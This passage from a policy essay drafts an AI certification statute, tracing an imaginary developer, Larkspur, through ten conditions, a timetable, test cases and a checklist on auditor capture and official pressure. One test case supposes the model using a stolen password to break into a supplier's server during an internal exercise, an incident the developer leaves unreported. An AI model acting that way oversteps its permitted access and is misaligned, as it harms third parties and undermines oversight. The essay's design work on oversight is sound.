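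Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. Under the proposal, companies could correct facts and identify security risks, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and the existence of any material disagreement. This is a good division of work, because a company can't easily argue that revealing the existence of a disagreement would create a security risk.

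The House bill would provide some of this protection. An IVO would send its full assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it before the government saw it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy that describes and justifies the redactions. It could redact what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or privacy.

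The "risk-prevention mechanisms" category could cover most of what an assessment criticises. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, who would have 30 days to decide whether it was proper. Neither the IVO that wrote the report nor a journalist could request a review, and the government's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bill also doesn't say that the developer must restore the text if the redaction is found improper. A drafter should require the developer to restore it within, say, five days, and let the IVO request a review.

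Publication should be much simpler for a procedural certifier because her findings are short:

> The certifier must publish each certificate or refusal on the day she signs it. The developer may ask the Security Reviewer to withhold a detail, but not the result, the number of an unmet condition, or the fact that it made the request.

This clause should bind the government as well as companies, because the administration has reportedly instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

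### Matching each safeguard to a pressure

| Pressure | Safeguard | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private calls from politicians or executives | A public log of contacts | Some people don't need to call |
| Refusal as a protest, or for no stated reason | Reasons from a fixed list | She can cite a condition falsely |
| Threats or offers involving her job, pay or budget | Penalties for interference | Slow, and hard to prove |
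| Stalling or absence | A deputy who takes over automatically | Somebody chooses a compliant deputy |
| A developer that rewards friendly auditors | Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | There are too few auditors |
| Friendship built up over years | Rotation | Each newcomer has to learn the system |
| Refusal despite a complete file | A court order within days | A rival uses the court to cause delay |
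| Suppression of an awkward result | Publication by the certifier | Redactions remove the useful part |

The contact log should cover everyone outside the certifier's office who discusses a pending file, including ministers:

> The certifier shall record the date, sender and subject of every such contact, and publish the record with her decision.

The press reported Trump's call to the Wayne County canvassers within days, but recordings of what he said emerged only three years later. A disclosure clause would require a certifier who received a similar call to publish its subject along with her decision, which might deter the caller. Security officials may have reasons to keep the content of a call secret, but they rarely have reasons to hide that they called.

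A refusal to certify should cite a numbered condition and the document behind it. If it doesn't, the file goes to the deputy the next morning. This rule deals with refusals like the one in Arapahoe County, Colorado, where Robinson reports that a board member who had declined to certify the 2026 primaries told people, "I don't need to give you an answer." The signature form should be equally specific. If the certifier has to write "9 of 40 tasks, report of 2 June" beside condition 7, anyone who wants a false certificate must persuade her to write a false number, which is much riskier for her than ticking a box.

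The interference ban should address workload, as the Boeing law does, and should cover officials as well as company managers. It needs an exception for ordinary complaints, since a developer must be free to say that the certifier has misread its file. The easiest way to do this is to permit any written submission that goes into the public log.

A deputy protects against a refusal by the certifier, but a politician could also use the deputy to bypass an honest certifier. The statute should name the deputy in advance and let that person act only if the certifier is absent, is late, or has refused without a valid reason. After a valid refusal, the file should go back to the developer or to court.

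Larger panels are another option. Suppose outsiders have an independent 10% chance of capturing any given signer:

| Who must sign | Chance that capture blocks a valid certificate | Chance that capture produces a false one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One certifier | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three members to agree on a certificate is clearly better than relying on one, and it's roughly what Colorado has. Requiring all three makes false certificates very rare but gives each member a veto. The benefit disappears if the same person appoints all three, because their chances of giving in to pressure are then no longer independent.

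Rotation needs the most caution. American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, and a similar limit would suit AI auditors. Much shorter terms would waste experience, because inspectors at the Vogtle nuclear plant needed only about half as many hours for the second reactor as for the first. Gujarat's three-year limit for environmental auditors also did little by itself, because each new auditor had the same incentive to please the client.

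## A worked example: one training run and one release

Larkspur, an imaginary developer, plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations followed by a public release. This example follows Larkspur's certificates from filing to signature. All names, dates and numbers are illustrative except the legal threshold of 10^26 operations and anything credited to a source.

There is no federal certificate to use as a model. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the White House Accord sets up no government certification process, and Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, reports that the bills in Congress on audits, pre-deployment evaluations and shutdowns have not yet become law. The draft therefore takes the post of Under Secretary for AI Security from the US House of Representatives bill and assumes that Congress has created it.

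Larkspur has 60,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation they perform 2.4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run's 3 × 10^26 operations take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. That total is three times the threshold that California, New York and Illinois share, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

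### The instrument

> **1. Certificates.** A developer shall not start a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a training certificate, or deploy the resulting model without a release certificate. A training certificate covers operations up to the limit written on it. At that limit the developer shall stop training until the Certifier signs for a higher one. Before signing for a higher limit, the Certifier shall check only conditions 1 and 6, within two working days.
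>
> **2. Duty to sign or refuse.** The Secretary shall appoint a Certifier and a Deputy. The Certifier shall sign if the file meets every condition in Schedule 1 for that stage, and shall otherwise refuse. She shall consider only the evidence in Schedule 1 and any waiver signed by the Under Secretary. She shall keep to the periods in Schedule 2. If a developer files again within 60 days of a refusal, she shall recheck only the conditions that failed.
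>
> **3. Powers the Certifier does not have.** The Certifier's duties are solely ministerial. She has no power to:
> (a) add, waive or vary a condition;
> (b) accept a substitute for listed evidence;
> (c) attach terms to a certificate, or delay one at anyone's request;
> (d) assess whether a model is safe or beneficial;
> (e) choose, replace or dismiss an auditor;
> (f) set or reduce a penalty.
> No rule, guidance or order may give her these powers. This section does not limit section 5.
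>
> **4. Auditors.** The Under Secretary shall draw a licensed auditor by lot for each file and pay it a fixed fee from a central fund. The auditor shall take no payment from the developer during the audit or for two years afterwards. It shall report any threat or offer to the Certifier within one day. Its report has no effect until the Certifier adopts it.
>
> **5. Referral.** If the Certifier or auditor sees evidence of a possible risk to life that no condition covers, the Certifier shall send it to the Secretary within 24 hours. The Secretary shall reply within five working days. If the file meets every condition, the Certifier shall sign on the last day of her period.
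>
> **6. Records.** The Certifier shall publish each certificate or refusal on the day she signs it, with the date, sender and subject of every outside contact about the file. She shall keep the file for ten years.
>
> **7. Penalties.** A developer that trains or deploys without a required certificate owes $6 million for each day it does so. The Attorney General shall collect this penalty, and may seek a penalty from anyone who threatens or rewards the Certifier or an auditor over a file.

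The ten-year period in section 6 matches California's AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for that long, as Mondaq explains. The US House bill would let a developer restrict its compliance auditor from copying or keeping documents. A check is hard to repeat if the auditor keeps no evidence, so in this example the Certifier puts the evidence in its own file.

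The $6 million figure is based on the cost of obeying. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 60,000 chips wastes $2.88 million a day. If the fine were the House bill's usual maximum of $1 million a day, it would be cheaper for Larkspur to keep training and pay it.

### Schedule 1: the ten conditions

Conditions 1 to 6 apply to training. All except condition 2 apply to release.

| Condition | Evidence | Checking method | Pass mark (illustrative) | Who checks |
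| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Computation | Chip order before training, bills afterwards | Multiply chip-hours by 1.44 × 10^18 | No more than the limit in condition 6 | Auditor |
| 2. Declared chips | Provider's list of serial numbers | Visit the site and compare 600 chips drawn at random | At least 597 match | Auditor |
| 3. Access to weights | Account list exported in front of the auditor | Compare with the approved list | No unmatched account | Auditor |
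| 4. Break-in test | Report and closure letter, sent directly by the outside firm | Match every critical problem to a closure | None open, report no more than 90 days old at filing | Auditor |
| 5. Shutdown drill | Timed log | Watch the developer stop every declared chip or running copy | All stopped within 30 minutes | Auditor |
| 6. Accepted safety case | Under Secretary's decision, dissent report and developer's reply | Compare fingerprints, stage, signer and limit | Unconditional and still in force | Certifier |
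| 7. Weapons test | Report from CAISI | Match the model's fingerprint and copy the scores | No more than 10 of 40 tasks in each of three runs | CAISI tests, Certifier compares |
| 8. Misuse filter | Report from a listed laboratory | Match the settings' fingerprint and copy the score | At least 990 of 1,000 sealed requests blocked | Laboratory tests, auditor compares |
| 9. Transparency report | Published page | Look for the 11 items in the House bill | Every item has an entry, and "none" counts | Certifier |
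| 10. Incident log | Complete log, with government receipts | Look for missing days and missing receipts | None missing | Auditor |

The reports for conditions 7 and 8 must be no more than 60 days old at filing. If the draft counted the 60 days back from the release instead, a slow official could cause good evidence to expire.

Condition 2 allows three mismatches because chips break and technicians replace them. The sample would fail more than 99% of the time if 2% of the chips weren't the declared ones, but only about 85% of the time if 1% weren't. The sample also can't detect chips in a building that Larkspur never declared.

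The shutdown drill follows a recommendation from the experts California Governor Newsom convened. They want developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Condition 10 uses existing paperwork. Large developers must send California a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The Certifier checks for the receipts but doesn't assess the summaries.

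### The two certificates

> **TRAINING CERTIFICATE (illustrative)**
> Larkspur, run L-1. Limit: 3 × 10^26 operations.
> 1. Planned chip-hours: 208 million
> 2. Chips matched: 598 of 600
> 3. Unmatched accounts: 0
> 4. Open critical problems: 0, report of 14 February 2028
> 5. Shutdown drill: 22 minutes, 1 March 2028
> 6. Safety case 81c4: accepted 24 March 2028 for training up to 3 × 10^26 operations
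>
> Waivers: none.
> I compared these entries with the evidence in Schedule 1. I have not assessed whether this run is safe.
> Signed: the Certifier, 17 April 2028

> **RELEASE CERTIFICATE (illustrative)**
> Larkspur, model L-1, weights 3f9a, settings c207. For use through Larkspur's servers only.
> 1. Operations counted: 3.0 × 10^26
> 3. Unmatched accounts: 0
> 4. Open critical problems: 0, report of 28 August 2028
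> 5. Shutdown drill: 17 minutes, 21 September 2028
> 6. Safety case d55e: accepted 23 October 2028 for this release
> 7. Weapons tasks completed: 7, 9 and 8 of 40
> 8. Requests blocked: 994 of 1,000
> 9. Transparency items present: 11 of 11
> 10. Missing days: 0. Missing receipts: 0
>
> Waivers: none. Emergency orders in force: none.
> I compared these entries with the evidence in Schedule 1. I have not assessed whether this model is safe.
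> Signed: the Certifier, 15 November 2028

### Schedule 2: from filing to signature

Larkspur sends its safety case to the Under Secretary on February 28 for training and September 25 for release, each time a week before it files. The Under Secretary has 20 working days to decide, ending on the day the file closes. The dates below are illustrative. They skip federal holidays and assume that everyone uses all the time allowed.

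| Step | Working days | Training, 2028 | Release, 2028 | If someone misses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer files | | March 6 | October 2 | Hold continues |
| Certifier lists missing documents | 5 | March 13 | October 10 | Her 15 days start anyway, but a condition without evidence still fails |
| Developer supplies them, and the file closes | 10 | March 27 | October 24 | Condition fails, and she refuses after checking the rest |
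| Under Secretary decides on the safety case | 20 from receipt | March 27 | October 24 | File stays open, and the Secretary has five days to decide |
| Auditor lists defects that the developer can correct | 5 from closing | April 3 | October 31 | Later deadlines move by the days lost |
| Developer corrects them | 3 | April 6 | November 3 | Auditor reports the condition as unmet |
| Auditor reports | 10 from closing | April 10 | November 7 | Auditor forfeits its fee, and a second one gets ten days |
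| Certifier signs or refuses | 15 from closing | April 17 | November 15 | File passes to the Deputy next morning |
| Deputy signs or refuses | 5 more | April 24 | November 22 | Hold continues, and a court can order a decision within five days |

Three days isn't enough to correct a failed weapons test, which requires a new version of the model.

The release takes 51 days from sending the safety case to the Certifier's signature. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on November 10, 2026, would allow about as much time. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require the National Security Agency to review a model within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, a developer could deploy the model under the bill, whereas Larkspur would have to keep waiting.

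One Certifier may not be enough for long. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, an average of about 57 new models a year. If each model needs two files and each file takes five days, the work would take about 570 working days a year, which would require two or three people.

The schedule also lets Larkspur use the finished model internally for 67 days, from the scheduled end of training on September 9 until the release certificate arrives. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California's recommendations call for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. A legislature worried about internal use could add a third certificate with conditions 3 to 7.

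### Test case 1: a missing report and a substitute

Larkspur files for release without a laboratory report on its misuse filter because the listed laboratory is fully booked until late November. On October 10 the Certifier marks the report as missing. Two days later Larkspur offers results from a test by its own staff, in which the filter blocked 4,980 of 5,000 requests.

This may well be the more demanding test, but the Certifier must reject it, because section 3(b) gives her no power to accept substitutes. Larkspur can ask the Under Secretary for a waiver. The Under Secretary must judge whether the substitute is at least as safe, and would have good reason to ask an independent laboratory to repeat some of the tests first. If the waiver arrives by October 24, the Certifier records its number beside condition 8. Otherwise she checks everything else and refuses:

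> 15 November 2028. I refused the release because condition 8 is unmet. The file contains no report from a listed laboratory and no waiver. On 12 October the developer offered its own report, which I did not assess. The file meets every other condition.

Larkspur can refile within 60 days with the laboratory's report, and the Certifier then rechecks only condition 8. The main problem is the shortage of laboratories, which the Certifier can't fix.

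### Test case 2: computation passes the declared limit

The chips run at 35% utilisation instead of 40%. On September 9 the total under the legal formula reaches 3 × 10^26, but according to Larkspur's logs the chips have performed only about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The run needs three more weeks, and Larkspur lets it continue over the weekend.

The weekly bill arrives on Monday, September 11. The Certifier must apply the formula, even though Larkspur's figure is probably closer to the truth:

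> On 11 September 2028, the count was 3.03 × 10^26 operations, above the limit of 3.00 × 10^26. The certificate does not cover operations above the limit. This notice was sent to the developer, the Under Secretary and the Attorney General.

Larkspur has to stop training immediately. The Attorney General collects $6 million for each day of training past the limit, and the Under Secretary decides whether to accept a safety case for a longer run. If Larkspur applies only now, the decision and the new certificate could take until October 12, and 31 days of idle chips would cost about $89 million.

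The developer could have avoided this by applying by August 8, when the count was about 2.3 × 10^26 and the low utilisation must have been obvious, or by declaring 3.5 × 10^26 from the start. Other developers will learn to declare generous limits, so the Under Secretary should ask them to justify the headroom.

### Test case 3: an incident that no condition covers

All the conditions for release are met. On October 30 the auditor reads a log entry from September 20, in which the model used a stolen password to enter a supplier's server during an internal exercise. Staff stopped it after 11 minutes. Larkspur never reported this because its lawyers decided it wasn't a critical safety incident.

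They might be right. The US House of Representatives bill's definition includes "loss of control" of a model but doesn't define it, and it counts deception only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the incident was reportable, Larkspur is already late, because New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Condition 10 requires receipts only for incidents that Larkspur classed as reportable, so Larkspur still meets it.

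The Certifier sends the entry to the Secretary the same day. The Secretary must reply by November 6, six working days before she signs on November 15. Under the House bill the Secretary could issue an emergency order if the evidence justified one. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained in substantial part on this model's outputs, so Larkspur couldn't escape it by releasing a slightly altered copy. If the Secretary doesn't act, the Certifier signs:

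> Condition 10 met. Referral sent 30 October. Secretary replied 6 November: no order, file sent to the Attorney General.

California officials might also act if the legislature adopts the experts' recommendations. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The halt would take effect before court review, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If that becomes law, referrals under section 5 should also go to California.

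### Test case 4: a senior official asks for a delay

The auditor's November 7 report shows that every condition has been met. The next day, a deputy secretary phones the Certifier and asks her to hold the certificate until December 1, after a trade summit.

She must refuse the request, log the call and sign by November 15. If the official has evidence of danger, the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Nobody else has a role. The public record reads:

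> 8 November 2028, telephone, Deputy Secretary: request to delay signature until 1 December. Certificate signed 9 November.

She could still do the official a smaller favour by waiting until the deadline, November 15, to sign. Section 3(c) forbids deliberate delay, but it would be hard to prove if she signed on time. The record would at least show a call on November 8, no referral, and a signature a week later.

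Dismissal is a bigger threat. If the Secretary dismissed the Certifier, the Deputy would take over under the same deadline. If the Secretary dismissed both, the release would stay on hold until someone filled one of the posts, perhaps after a court order. This pressure would be less effective under the American AI Security Act, but an official could then get a model released without review by telling the reviewers to do nothing.

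### Test case 5: the developer threatens to change auditors

On October 31 the auditor finds an account with access to the weights that isn't on the approved list. It belongs to a contractor who left in August. A Larkspur vice president tells the audit firm to drop the finding or lose the company's annual audit in Illinois, where the developer chooses its own auditor.

The auditor reports the threat to the Certifier, who logs it and keeps the same auditor, because neither she nor Larkspur can replace one. She repeats the check of condition 3 herself. The Attorney General decides whether to seek a penalty. Larkspur has until November 3 to delete the account, which takes a few minutes, and then the condition is met:

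For condition 3, there was one unmatched account on 31 October and none on 3 November. The auditor reported a threat on 31 October concerning other work. The report went to the Attorney General, and the same auditor stayed on.

In practice, the pressure on auditors is usually gentler. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The Californian experts suggest that the state should consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, much as section 4 does.

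Section 4 also bars this firm from taking the Illinois job for two years, so the threat should have little effect. But a developer could still offer the lead auditor a job. According to Mondaq, California bars an auditor from assigning anyone who, in the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A drafter should add a similar ban on audit staff taking jobs at companies they recently audited.

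### Reviewing a draft

A reviewer should start with the cross-references. The US House of Representatives bill refers to the computing threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but that section numbers its definitions and the threshold is in paragraph (12). A certifier with no power to interpret the text shouldn't have to work out what Congress meant, though a judge probably could.

| Question for any draft | This draft |
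| --- | --- |
| Does every cross-reference lead to the right text? | Yes, but check again after each amendment |
| Must the certifier sign a complete file and refuse an incomplete one? | Yes, section 2 |
| Would two certifiers reach the same result? | **Judgement remains:** in condition 4, the break-in firm decides which problems are critical |
| Has a named person accepted the risk? | **Judgement remains:** the Under Secretary decides whether the safety case in condition 6 is good enough |
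| Can the certifier report a danger outside the list? | **Judgement remains:** in section 5, she decides what is a "possible risk to life" |
| Does each measurement have a formula, a sample or a fixed number of attempts? | Yes, conditions 1, 2, 7 and 8 |
| Do the deadlines work on a real calendar, with a consequence for each? | Yes, but staffing needs will grow |
| Can an official's delay make evidence expire? | No, its age counts from filing |
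| Is breaking the rule more expensive than obeying it? | Yes, at $2 per chip-hour and 60,000 chips, but a larger run needs a larger penalty |
| Can the developer choose or reward the auditor? | Not with payment, but it can still offer staff jobs |
| What can the developer do without a certificate? | Use the finished model internally |
| Can one person block everything? | Yes, a Secretary who dismisses both signers, until a court or a new appointment ends the delay |
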